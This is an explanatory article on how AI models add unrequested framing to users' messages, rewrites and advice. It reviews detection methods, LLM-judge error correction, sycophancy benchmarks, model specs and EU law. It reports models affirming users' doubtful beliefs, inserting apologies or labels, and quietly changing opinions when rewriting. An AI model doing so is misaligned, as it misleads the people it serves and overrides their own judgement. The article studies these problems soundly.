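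The ratings are approximate. Over 95 percent fell within one level of a human rating, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except those humans rated severe.

The model often agreed emphatically with something the user already suspected, and seldom invented a belief. These suspicions were most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. In some conversations about relationships, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users accepted the label and asked what to do next. Such a label can replace the user's account of a few arguments with a theory about the partner's character.

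Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had been affected, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 percent, but found none for value judgements. This is weak evidence about how often people adopt a model's moral verdicts, because the method relied on users showing in the chat that something had gone wrong. A user who has come to regard the model's verdict on a partner as their own has no reason to indicate a problem.

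A chat log also leaves out what happens before and after the conversation. A user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have believed the same thing for years, or may change their mind after talking to a friend. Nobody can see what the user would have concluded from a different reply. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a belief from one to the next. Neither they nor Mehta and colleagues asked users where they thought their beliefs had come from.

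In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People choose which conversations to rate, so the sample isn't typical. The ratings also don't establish that training encourages such replies. On 360 prompts designed to invite them, a model that Anthropic had trained to predict people's preferences neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged them.

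Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief still had above-average ratings, but those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements were rated well below average. Some users sent messages drafted by Claude and only afterwards recognised that the words weren't theirs. They wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

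## How to detect framing that a model has added

Comparing the model's output with a saved copy of what the user typed is a more reliable way to detect added framing than asking the user, because people often misremember which ideas came from a chatbot.

### Checking each claim against the prompt

The most direct method is to split the output into claims and check whether the user's input entails each one fully, partly or not at all. Zou and colleagues did this sentence by sentence in their study of peer reviews. A program split each generated review into sentences and discarded those shorter than ten tokens, which were mostly headings. GPT-4o then compared the sentences, one at a time, with the original review or, for expanded reviews, with only the criticisms that the generating model had been given. It labelled each sentence "Human", "Hybrid" or "AI" and gave a one-sentence explanation.

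This protocol would miss nearly everything in the note to the sister if it were applied unchanged. The program would discard "I'm sorry about our argument" and the sentences about boundaries and about work before they reached GPT-4o, because they are too short. A check on personal messages has to keep short sentences.

A long sentence can also mix content that follows from the prompt with content that doesn't, as when the note reads, "I'm sorry about our argument, and I want to respect your boundaries, so write back when you can." The correct label for this sentence is "partly", which doesn't show which parts the model added. Splitting the sentence into claims and labeling each one is more informative.

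| Claim | Does the prompt entail it? |
|---|---|
| The user and the sister had an argument. | No |
| The user regrets the argument. | No |
| The sister has set boundaries. | No |
| The user wants to respect them. | No |
| The sister hasn't written back. | Fully |
| The user would like a reply. | Partly |

The sentence presupposes, without asserting, that there was an argument and that the sister has set boundaries. Anyone who splits the sentence into separate claims has to list these presuppositions as well as the assertions. Otherwise the list will contain only the claims that the user is sorry and respectful, and nobody will check the two premises most likely to cause trouble.

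Zou and colleagues don't report any human check of GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o labeled 5.5 to 8.8 percent of the paraphrased sentences unsupported, but only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the paraphrased sentences in the final dataset have that label. The ratio of fully to partly supported sentences is about the same in both sets of figures, so the researchers probably removed most of the unsupported sentences, though they don't mention or explain this. If they removed them because the labels looked wrong, the true rate of added content in paraphrases is much lower than the published rate.

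An entailment check, like a faithfulness check on a summary, can't detect a change of emphasis that adds no claim, even if every label is right. Both halves of "You're my sister, and you haven't replied for a week" come from the prompt, but together they suggest that a sister owes a reply. Somebody has to read the whole note to catch this.

### Detecting ideas when the prompt is missing

A teacher or editor who receives a finished text usually can't see the prompt behind it. Most AI detectors look for wording typical of models, which is weak evidence of who thought of the content. A writer may have asked a model to polish their own argument, or may have put a model's argument into their own words.

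*IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that works from an outline of a document instead of its full text. A model lists what the document does, giving each item a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of its content. For training, another model paraphrased the outlines to remove wording left over from the original documents. The detector learned from a million web documents labeled by Pangram, a commercial detector that classifies text by its wording.

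Pangram's labels are a plausible choice for training a detector of ideas because the words and ideas in a typical document probably have the same source, and an outline leaves the detector little except ideas to learn from. As a control, the researchers trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents with the same labels.

The detectors differed most when the ideas and the wording had different sources. The table gives the percentage of documents for which each detector correctly identified the source of the ideas.

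| Documents | Source of the ideas | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts that a model polished, paraphrased or rewrote (12 benchmarks) | Human | 94.7 | 50.7 | 43.8 |
| Stories that people wrote from a model's outline (50 stories) | AI | 68.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

EditLens, an open detector of wording, also flagged none of the 50 stories. The 94.7 percent means little by itself, because a detector that labeled everything human would score 100 percent on that test. But IdeaLens also flagged 91.1 percent of entirely generated documents and only 0.6 percent of entirely human ones.

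Another experiment varied how much of the plan came from a person. Models in the GPT-5.6 family wrote documents from prompts that ranged from a bare topic to a full outline of a human text. IdeaLens flagged 94.9 percent of the documents written from a topic alone, but only 6.8 percent of those written from a full human outline. Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4 percent of the documents written from a full human outline. When the outlines came from generated texts, IdeaLens flagged over 96 percent of the documents at every level of detail, which suggests that more detailed prompts don't by themselves make text look more human to it.

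The result for the human-written stories is less certain. Seventeen computer science students and faculty wrote them, and there were so few that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 54 to 79 percent. Of the 16 stories that IdeaLens missed, 12 had elements of fantasy or speculative fiction, and the missed stories generally added events or details to the outline. Some of their ideas were human, so it is a little harsh to call these misses errors. When IdeaLens received the full text instead of an outline, it flagged only 6 percent of the stories.

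IdeaLens is not much help with a short text such as a note to a sister, because it was trained on documents of at least 500 words and works less well on shorter ones. It also gives one verdict for a whole document, whereas an added frame may be a single sentence in something the user otherwise planned. It does not use the prompt, so it can recognise only what generated ideas are usually like, and it may attribute a very generic point to a model when a person thought of it independently.

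IdeaLens seems to detect generic content, among other things. Rajendhran and colleagues found that it associates AI with details that would suit any similar subject, claims that go beyond their evidence and a lack of downsides. For example, "Take all the space you need" would suit almost any relative who has gone quiet. In the peer reviews, GPT-4o judged that 44.5 percent of the models' points required no access to the paper, compared with 18.0 percent of the human points. But when Zou and colleagues moved points to an unrelated paper, 24.0 percent of the models' points and 21.5 percent of the human ones still held. That gap should have been wider if the models' points were so much more generic, so a generic sentence is only a hint that a model supplied the idea.

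Zou and colleagues also trained a detector, giving it the paper and the neighbouring sentences but not the reviewer's input. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its findings that are right, were 92 to 94 out of 100 on the original sentences. They fell to between 66 and 68 after GPT-4o rewrote the generated sentences in a plain, uniform style. The human-written sentences kept their original style, which could still have helped the detector identify them, so even the lower scores may overstate its performance.

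### When an edit changes the user's opinion

If the user supplies a sentence and asks only for a rewording, any change of opinion is unrequested. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for such changes under the name "sneaking", one of six manipulative behaviours covered by its 660 prompts. The sneaking prompts are requests to rephrase, correct or summarise an opinion. One contains the opinion that traditional news outlets are "obsolete and irrelevant today", and another is a request to summarise a call to expand the death penalty "while maintaining the stance". Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and a judge model decided whether each reply had changed the original meaning or opinion.

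The benchmark's best-known result, that sneaking occurred in 79 percent of replies, is based on GPT-4o's judgments. Gemini 1.5 Pro found sneaking in 66 percent of the same replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it in 49 percent. Each judge agreed with human annotators on only 72 to 78 percent of a sample (Cohen's kappa of 0.42 to 0.56).

The yes-or-no label also doesn't record the kind or direction of a change. A model counts as sneaking whether it weakens a claim by rewriting "obsolete and irrelevant" as "less relevant", which may just be drift, or adds an argument for the other side, such as "despite their vital role in democracy". The term "sneaking" also suggests an intention to deceive, which the test doesn't measure. All 14 models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no published rerun on current ones.

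### Listing the assumptions in generated code

An alternative to judging the finished output is to have a model list the choices behind it. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, does this for code. A choice counts as an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

1. The prompt doesn't state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. A different choice would also satisfy the prompt, but would make the code behave differently for some permitted input.

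One prompt asks for a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line solution returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers. It stops at the first pair it finds, and if there is none, it returns an empty list instead of raising an error. The prompt specifies none of this, and a developer could easily miss it when reading the code.

AssumptionMiner finds such choices by giving a model the prompt and the code and asking it to list every decision the prompt doesn't require, with a realistic alternative for each. The developer can then change an assumption, and the tool rewrites only the affected code.

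Wu tested this on 180 programming tasks with 676 listed assumptions. The best combination of open models had an F1 score of 0.816 (out of 1) when a match needed only the right category, such as error handling, and 0.66 when the description also had to refer to the same decision. The lower score is more relevant to users, because they need to know which assumption to fix, not just that the code contains one about errors.

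GPT-4o produced the reference list, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o more than success at finding every assumption. Two developers checked the list for 30 of the tasks. They removed two of the 111 entries and added none, so the list may still lack assumptions that GPT-4o overlooked. The tests covered GPT-4o and open models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 families, but no current flagship models.

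Asking for alternatives would work for prose too. A model that has drafted "I want to respect your boundaries" could add that the sister may simply be busy, which would show the user that the draft was based on only one possible explanation. The third condition is harder to apply to prose. A user can run two versions of a program on the same input and compare the results, but can't send the sister two notes and see which reply is warmer.

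### Measuring slant across many requests

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests for habitual slant by combining 3,916 templates from real requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, which makes about 2.49 million prompts. The experiments used a sample of 1,000 templates.

Llama 3.1 70B placed each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. On 500 responses with human labels, its average F1 score across the labels was 0.77. Most of its errors were between "only" and "mostly", and it almost never swapped pro and con.

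With neutral wording, all eight models took a consistent stance on at least 70 percent of the issues. A stance counted as consistent if at least half of a model's responses on an issue had the same label. GPT-4o-mini took a consistent stance on 180 of the 212 issues. Its stance was neutral on 69 of these and positive or negative on the other 111.

This count may understate the slant. If 40 percent of the responses on an issue were "only pro" and another 40 percent "mostly pro", no label would reach half, and the issue would count as having no consistent stance. But some of the slant is welcome, since few users want a balanced essay on domestic violence. The test also doesn't compare models with people, who may well take a side too when asked to write a blog post about capitalism.

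Stance, like sentiment, is only part of a frame. Two neutral essays on AI regulation can frame the problem differently, one as lost jobs and the other as national security. Röttger and colleagues ran their tests in November 2024, so the results don't show whether current models behave the same way. Because the templates and issues are separate, researchers could rerun the test on newer models or with different issues.

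### How models judge one another's alternatives

Most of these methods rely on an LLM judge, which may approve of the same additions that models tend to make. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its dataset has 307 moral dilemmas, each with two original options, an added compromise, and an added reframed alternative that changes what the conflict is about. People wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Human participants and 15 models then chose one of the four options in each dilemma.

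The table shows how often they chose either of the added options. Choosing at random would give 50 percent.

| Who chose | Added options by people | Added options by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 90.2 |
| Other closed models | 45.4 | 86.1 |
| Open models | 34.5 | 75.1 |
| All 15 models | 41.0 | 82.0 |

No model or person in this experiment chose between a human alternative and a GPT-5 alternative to the same dilemma, so the 82 percent isn't the rate at which models preferred GPT-5's alternatives to human ones. The two sets of dilemmas may differ, and Choi and colleagues call the gap descriptive, not causal. But if GPT-5's set had contained worse original options, people, like the models, should have chosen the alternatives more often there, and they hardly did.

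GPT-5 favouring its own work also doesn't fully explain the gap, which was almost as large for the other models. The models may share a preference for how models write alternatives, or they may be responding to real quality. In a separate evaluation, expert raters gave GPT-5's reframed alternatives 90 out of 100 for shifting the frame of the conflict, and gave human-written ones 60. Either way, the models chose differently from ordinary participants, who are more like users than the experts are. A judge with the same preference might accept a model's reframing as a sensible part of an answer when the user would have found it unnecessary, though Choi and colleagues didn't test that.

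### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If people label a sample of the same texts, researchers can estimate how often a judge is wrong and correct its overall rate. Sensitivity is the share of framed answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of unframed answers that it correctly passes. The rate the judge reports is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

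Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose a judge flags 30 percent of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9:

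true = (0.30 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70 ≈ 28.6%

Of 1,000 answers, about 286 would contain an added frame. The judge would flag 229 of those and 71 of the other 714, for a total of 300.

In this example, the missed frames and false alarms nearly cancel, but they don't when added frames are rare. The same judge would flag 10 percent of a set with no added frames. This is a serious concern for the paraphrased peer reviews, because at a specificity of about 0.91, false alarms alone would produce the published rates. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative result if the observed rate is lower than the false-alarm rate. That usually means the specificity estimate is wrong or the sample is too small.

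DarkBench shows how much the correction can matter. It doesn't report specificities, but its agreement figures are enough to calculate them if "agreement on yes" means the share of human "yes" labels that the judge matched. Kappas calculated on that assumption are close to the published ones.

| Judge | Observed sneaking | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.95 | 0.47 | 62% |
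| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66% | 0.90 | 0.57 | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 52% |

GPT-4o caught nearly every reply that people considered changed, but it also flagged more than half of those they considered faithful. Correcting for such errors narrows the spread between the judges from 30 percentage points to 13 and suggests that sneaking occurred in about 50 to 60 percent of replies, not 79. The inputs are rounded, so each corrected rate could be off by several points.

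Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If the 0.8 and 0.9 in the worked example came from 50 framed and 50 unframed answers, and the judge had labelled 1,000 answers, the 95 percent interval around 28.6 percent would run from about 18 to 39 percent. The estimate also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, a problem described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, raising the observed rate from 53 to 55 percent raises the corrected rate from 30 to 50 percent.

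A judge that reports no failures may have missed them all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in a set of customer transactions and reported none in one batch. Only independent human labels can show whether that batch was clean.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers measured both on pairs of reviews that included at least one by an AI system, then also applied them to pairs of human reviews, an extension they call plausible but untested. The same assumption would be risky in a comparison of human and generated notes, because a judge may flag one kind of writing less readily. Each kind needs its own human labels. The correction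 only adjusts the overall rate, so it can't show which of the flagged notes contain an added frame.

### A combined procedure

None of these studies combines a human baseline, an entailment check, a measure of direction and a test of whether users notice the framing. A study of personal messages could combine all four by recruiting a few hundred people who each have a real message to write, since only the person asking knows whether, for example, there was an argument.

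The researchers give each request to a model and a human helper, with the same prompt and target length, and use the helper's note as the baseline. People also add warmth and guess at reasons, so the number of additions in the model's notes means little without this baseline. But if helpers and models both tend to apologise for arguments nobody mentioned, comparing them will make the habit look normal, so the researchers should report both rates and not just the difference.

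Raters who don't know who wrote each note split it into claims, including presuppositions, and mark the claims that the prompt entails. They delete each of the other claims, one at a time, and check whether the note still does its job. A judge model can label the remaining notes once people have labelled enough human and generated notes to estimate the model's errors on each kind separately.

Other raters score each note as a whole, for example from −2 (blames the sister) to +2 (blames the user). The average score shows the direction of any slant, and the difference between that average and the helpers' shows how much of the slant is specific to the model. This step can catch "You're my sister, and you haven't replied for a week", which passes the entailment check. The researchers should also report how far individual notes differ from their baseline in either direction.

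Finally, each user receives one of the two notes at random and edits it until they are willing to send it. The researchers wait until then to ask them to mark anything in the original draft that they hadn't told the writer, since asking earlier would prompt them to look for additions. Some drafts should contain nothing new, to show how often people mark their own information by mistake. A user who marks the line about boundaries and says they kept it because it was kind has accepted a suggestion. A user who keeps the line but doesn't mark it probably never noticed that someone else had added it.

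## When an added framing helps, and what limits it when it does not

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longboarder who asked how to become more fearless after a couple of bad falls and a near miss with a car. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. A human adviser replied that the user sounded normal and healthy, and that fear was a good ally. The user hadn't asked whether fearlessness was a good idea, so the human reply was the one that added an unrequested framing, and it was probably also the better advice.

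### The case for departing from the prompt

The longboarder's problem was badly posed. Other users start from a false premise or describe only one side of a quarrel. A model that never departs from the prompt will accept all of these framings and help anyway, which is why researchers treat too much acceptance as a form of sycophancy.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the later version of that study, measured how often 11 models left the user's framing unchallenged. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, models left it unchallenged in 88 percent of replies, compared with 60 percent for people. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83 percent of the time. The tests ran between March and September 2025, and the newest model, GPT-5, left the framing unchallenged in about 82 percent of its replies.

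Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the human rate is a comparison, not a target. Many requests for advice have nothing wrong with them. For example, someone who asks how to make friends after having a baby doesn't need the problem redefined.

They therefore also used 3,777 statements from Reddit that contain a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models failed to challenge the assumption in 86 percent of cases, and GPT-5 in about 95 percent. These statements had no human replies for comparison.

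Another test used 1,591 conflicts, each described in the original poster's account and in a version GPT-4o wrote from the other party's perspective. On average, the models accepted the framing of both accounts in 76 percent of pairs. They may be adapting to whoever is speaking, or they may be accepting most accounts indiscriminately, since a model that accepted 87 percent of all accounts at random would accept both sides in 0.87 × 0.87, or about 76 percent, of pairs. Either way, the model is little help to a user who has left out the other person's side.

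Cheng and colleagues also found that people prefer sycophancy in the form of validation and indirectness. But in the preference datasets they examined, preferred replies accepted the user's framing no more often than rejected ones, so raters' preferences don't obviously explain why models so rarely challenge that framing.

### Telling a model to challenge the user

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to accept the user's framing less often. Cheng and colleagues first gave this instruction without qualification, and the models stopped affirming users even where affirmation was appropriate. They then added the words "when it is appropriate to do so". The table shows how often GPT-4o accepted the user's framing, as a percentage calculated from the published differences from the baseline.

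| Prompt | Advice requests | Statements with a doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 94 | 84 |
| Accept less, when appropriate | 2 | 98 |
| User's text rewritten in the third person | 83 | 68 |
| Give two opposite perspectives | 51 | 21 |

With the qualified instruction, GPT-4o challenged nearly every ordinary request and almost none of the doubtful assumptions, roughly the reverse of what a user needs. Llama 3.3 70B, given the same kind of instruction, challenged nearly everything in both sets.

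A low acceptance rate also does not measure the quality of the challenge. In the earlier version of the study, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o's prompted replies often challenged the framing superficially, without the useful point that a person would make. Such replies score well on the benchmark but are poor advice. Cheng and colleagues based this finding on reading examples, not on a count.

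The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to prefer replies that challenge a request's framing in cases where people had challenged it. This did no better, and the model accepted framings about as often as before. Fine-tuning it against several kinds of sycophancy at once worked better, although it still accepted more of the framings in advice requests than people did.

### Separating warmth from deference

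A model can disagree with someone and still acknowledge their point of view. Psychologists call this conversational receptiveness. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* contains evidence that common measures of sycophancy conflate receptiveness with deference, which means changing one's judgement to suit the user.

The researchers took Reddit comments telling a poster that they were in the wrong and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite them to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 percent of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic. That score adds up four indicators, and only one of them is accepting the user's framing, so the result doesn't show that ELEPHANT's framing measure also mistakes receptiveness for sycophancy.

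In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared original replies with versions rewritten to be more receptive. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, and those who agreed that the poster was in the wrong rated them 1.66 points higher. Rewriting model-written replies raised ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already fairly receptive. Participants also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions, but they were predicting a stranger's reaction, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone changed their mind.

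To measure deference, the researchers gave each model the same conflict twice, once as the user told it and once in a neutral third-person version. Let *m* be the share of cases in which the model blamed the user less when the user told the story, and *h* the share in which it blamed them more. The deference score is then

1/2 + (*m* − *h*)/2

A score of 0.5 means the user's telling made no difference on average. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Asking Claude to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, with lenient changes outnumbering harsh ones by 12 percentage points. Gemini's score rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When both models wrote their answer before revising only its manner, they became much more receptive, but their scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50.

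So a model can learn to be tactful without giving in, provided it settles its judgement before its wording. The baseline scores, from 2026 models, are also reassuring. But a score of 0.5 could hide large changes in both directions. The test also measures who gets the blame, and a model could keep its verdict while accepting a doubtful account of what the other person intended.

### The argument from autonomy

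The opposing argument is that people can't evaluate a framing they don't notice. If a user asks for a message to their sister and the model adds an apology, the model has decided for them whether to apologise. They can reconsider only if they notice that there was a decision to make. On this view, adding the apology is a fault even if the siblings really did quarrel.

Friends frame things too, and nobody expects them to announce it, but they usually know the people involved and have to live with the results. Cheng and colleagues point out that a friend who advises on a quarrel may consider everyone it affects, and that a model has no part in the relationships that would hold a human adviser accountable. A friend's habits of thought also affect only a few people, while millions may use the same model.

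A stronger reply is that respect for autonomy is also a reason to speak up. The longboarder who treats fear as a defect doesn't choose more freely because the adviser avoids questioning that view. A decision based on a mistake is less autonomous, and an adviser who withholds a relevant doubt leaves the mistake in place.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the objection is to hidden additions, and additions can help without being hidden. An addition should be acceptable if the user can tell that the model supplied it, if it could change what the user does, and if the user can ignore it without losing the rest of the answer.

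GPT-5's reply to a user who complained about a "psycho girlfriend" meets all three conditions. It suggested looking at specific behaviour instead of labels, and asked what had been happening. The user can see the disagreement and either respond to it or insist on the label. A line about boundaries added to the sister's note fails the first condition.

A framing that is easy to decline should still be stated clearly. The woman whose husband monitored her phone needs to be told plainly that this is controlling behaviour, and she remains free to reject that description.

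### Autocomplete, where marking is impractical

Autocomplete seems to meet two of the conditions. Writers can see that a suggestion comes from the tool, and they can decline it by typing something else. One-sided suggestions still shifted writers' opinions.

The writer sees each suggestion, but the slant only becomes apparent over many of them, so marking who wrote the words is not enough. A note explaining the slant would hardly fit, because it would often be longer than the suggestion. General warnings before or after writing didn't reliably help.

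If the tool can't mark a frame, the safest rule is not to supply one. It could finish a sentence whose point the writer has already made, but offer nothing after "In my view". This would make it less useful to people who are short of ideas, but they could ask for arguments in a separate panel with room for both sides. Even a one-sided list of arguments moved opinions less than autocomplete did.

The rule isn't perfect, since even the end of a sentence can be mild or harsh, but it at least returns the choice of argument to the writer.

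### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI has changed its position on how far a model may try to influence the user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the defaults in the first version, including asking clarifying questions when necessary and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Read literally, the second default would discourage a model from correcting a false premise. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of a later version, instead describes a balance in which models avoid steering users with an agenda and help them make their own best decisions.

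According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the later rules also prohibit steering users by selectively stressing or omitting important perspectives, so an answer on climate policy should include both economic and environmental arguments. A developer may give the model a specialised role but may not present it as neutral while secretly using it to promote an agenda. Users and developers can override most of the other guidelines.

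Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly rules out misleading people through selective framing and discourages moralising when nobody has asked for moral guidance. Under it, Claude should also volunteer useful information and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Its test for manipulation is whether Claude could comfortably disclose how it is influencing someone.

That test works for deliberate influence but less well for habits. A model that uses a stock phrase about boundaries out of habit has no strategy to disclose, but the phrase still reframes the issue for the user.

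Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly on emphasis. Anthropic allows Claude to choose what to stress out of compassion, as long as the result isn't misleading. If a user asks whether they visited a dying parent often enough, Claude could dwell on the visits they did make. That would be kind and accurate, but Claude would still be choosing a frame without saying so. OpenAI's rule sounds stricter, but its examples concern public controversies, so both companies might well want the same reply to the grieving user.

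### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Most of the evidence on remedies concerns what models write, and much less of it concerns what users then do.

Asking for two opposite perspectives worked best in ELEPHANT. It cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate on advice requests from 94 to 51 percent, not far below the human rate, and had a larger effect on doubtful assumptions, where a challenge is more useful. A user who sees two framings also knows there was a choice. But a model can choose two perspectives that share a premise, such as two views on how to apologise for an argument that never happened. Cheng and colleagues add that people may not want opposing takes on a sensitive subject.

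Clarifying questions are the only remedy that can bring in facts the model doesn't have. Asking the user why the sister might be silent could remove the need to guess. Cheng and colleagues suggest follow-up questions to reduce unquestioned framing, but warn that asking for evidence every time would spoil the conversation. Models rarely ask questions unprompted, and telling GPT-3.5 to ask more didn't make it better at choosing when to ask.

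Stating an assumption suits cases where the model can recognise the problem, as GPT-6 Astra usually did when explaining its child welfare code. This protects people only if the analyst reads the explanation and acts on it, which that experiment didn't test. A specific statement should be easier to act on than a general warning about bias, because the reader knows what to check.

Visible edits, such as tracked changes, would help most when the model changes little. In the student essay where Claude reversed the weighing of pros and cons, tracked changes would have shown the old and new wording of the conclusion side by side. When a model rewrites nearly every sentence, the markup covers the whole page, and a reader will probably give up and accept everything. A tool could list changes to claims separately from changes to wording, but it would have to tell the two apart, which current measures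 do poorly.

Writing one's own view first is the remedy users can adopt without the developer's help. It leaves a copy to compare with the model's version and should make it easier to tell later who contributed what. It doesn't make people immune to influence. People in the face experiment answered first and still drifted, and reporting an opinion weeks beforehand didn't protect the autocomplete users. Neither group had written out their reasons, and doing so might make an opinion more stable than giving an answer alone.

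For a personal message, the most sensible approach seems to be writing a rough version first and asking the model to mark its changes. For advice, asking the model for two framings and a question about the missing facts would probably help more.

### Whether EU law covers this influence

Users can protect themselves only from additions they can detect. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European Union law fails to address much of what users can't detect, including slant that a platform's editing tool introduces into millions of posts. They examine the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the models behind them, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms.

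| Provision | What it covers | Why they doubt that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Makers of general-purpose models must document tests and limitations | It is unclear whether they must test for slanted edits or disclose them |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks | A biased edit probably doesn't count as a systemic risk |
| AI Act, Annex III | Systems intended to influence elections or voting count as high-risk | Editing tools don't have that intended purpose |
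| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Those who publish generated text to inform the public must disclose it | Platforms seldom publish in that role, and text under human editorial control is exempt |
| DSA, Article 34 | Very large platforms must assess systemic risks, including to civic discourse | Nobody has established that biased edits cause such harm |

They wrongly describe the AI Act as not yet in force. It entered into force in August 2024, though some of its duties apply only later. The mistake doesn't affect their main argument, which is about what the provisions cover.

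Their reading of the DSA is more open to challenge. They say that biased outputs don't seem to amount to misinformation, which has to be false or misleading. But Article 34 lists effects on civic discourse separately from illegal content, and it covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. A platform might therefore have to assess a slanted editing tool before anyone has proved that it changed public opinion. It is uncertain whether a regulator or court would agree, and a duty to assess a risk is much weaker than a duty to remove the slant.

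The University of Oxford's press release *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* is more definite than the study it describes. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that current law is unlikely to offer protection and that parts of the AI Act could apply if further research established a causal link to opinions or votes.

They don't discuss the AI Act's ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), which at first seems the most relevant rule. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that subtle steering by language models probably falls outside the ban, because it requires purposeful manipulation and significant harm. The point about purpose is too strong, since the article also covers subliminal techniques and applies to techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The harm requirement is the bigger obstacle, because a milder tweet or an unnecessary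 apology would rarely meet it, even if millions of such small changes mattered together. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) concludes more cautiously that undisclosed steering is a difficult boundary case and not automatically a violation.

Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, are somewhat less pessimistic about existing law. They think both acts can reduce bias somewhat by regulating training data and requiring platforms to manage risk, but mostly as a by-product of rules written for other purposes. They recommend adding competition policy and ongoing oversight of how companies design these systems. Competition would give users other models to choose from, though it would help less if the models lean the same way, as those in the editing experiments mostly did.

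Disclosure rules have a similar weakness. A label can mark a post as AI-generated without showing whether the model changed the opinion. Publishing the platform's instructions reveals more, as it did with the guideline behind Grok's explanations of posts on X. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* discusses secure hardware that could prove which instructions a system actually ran. This would expose a platform that published one set of instructions and used another, but people would still have to judge whether the published ones were fair.
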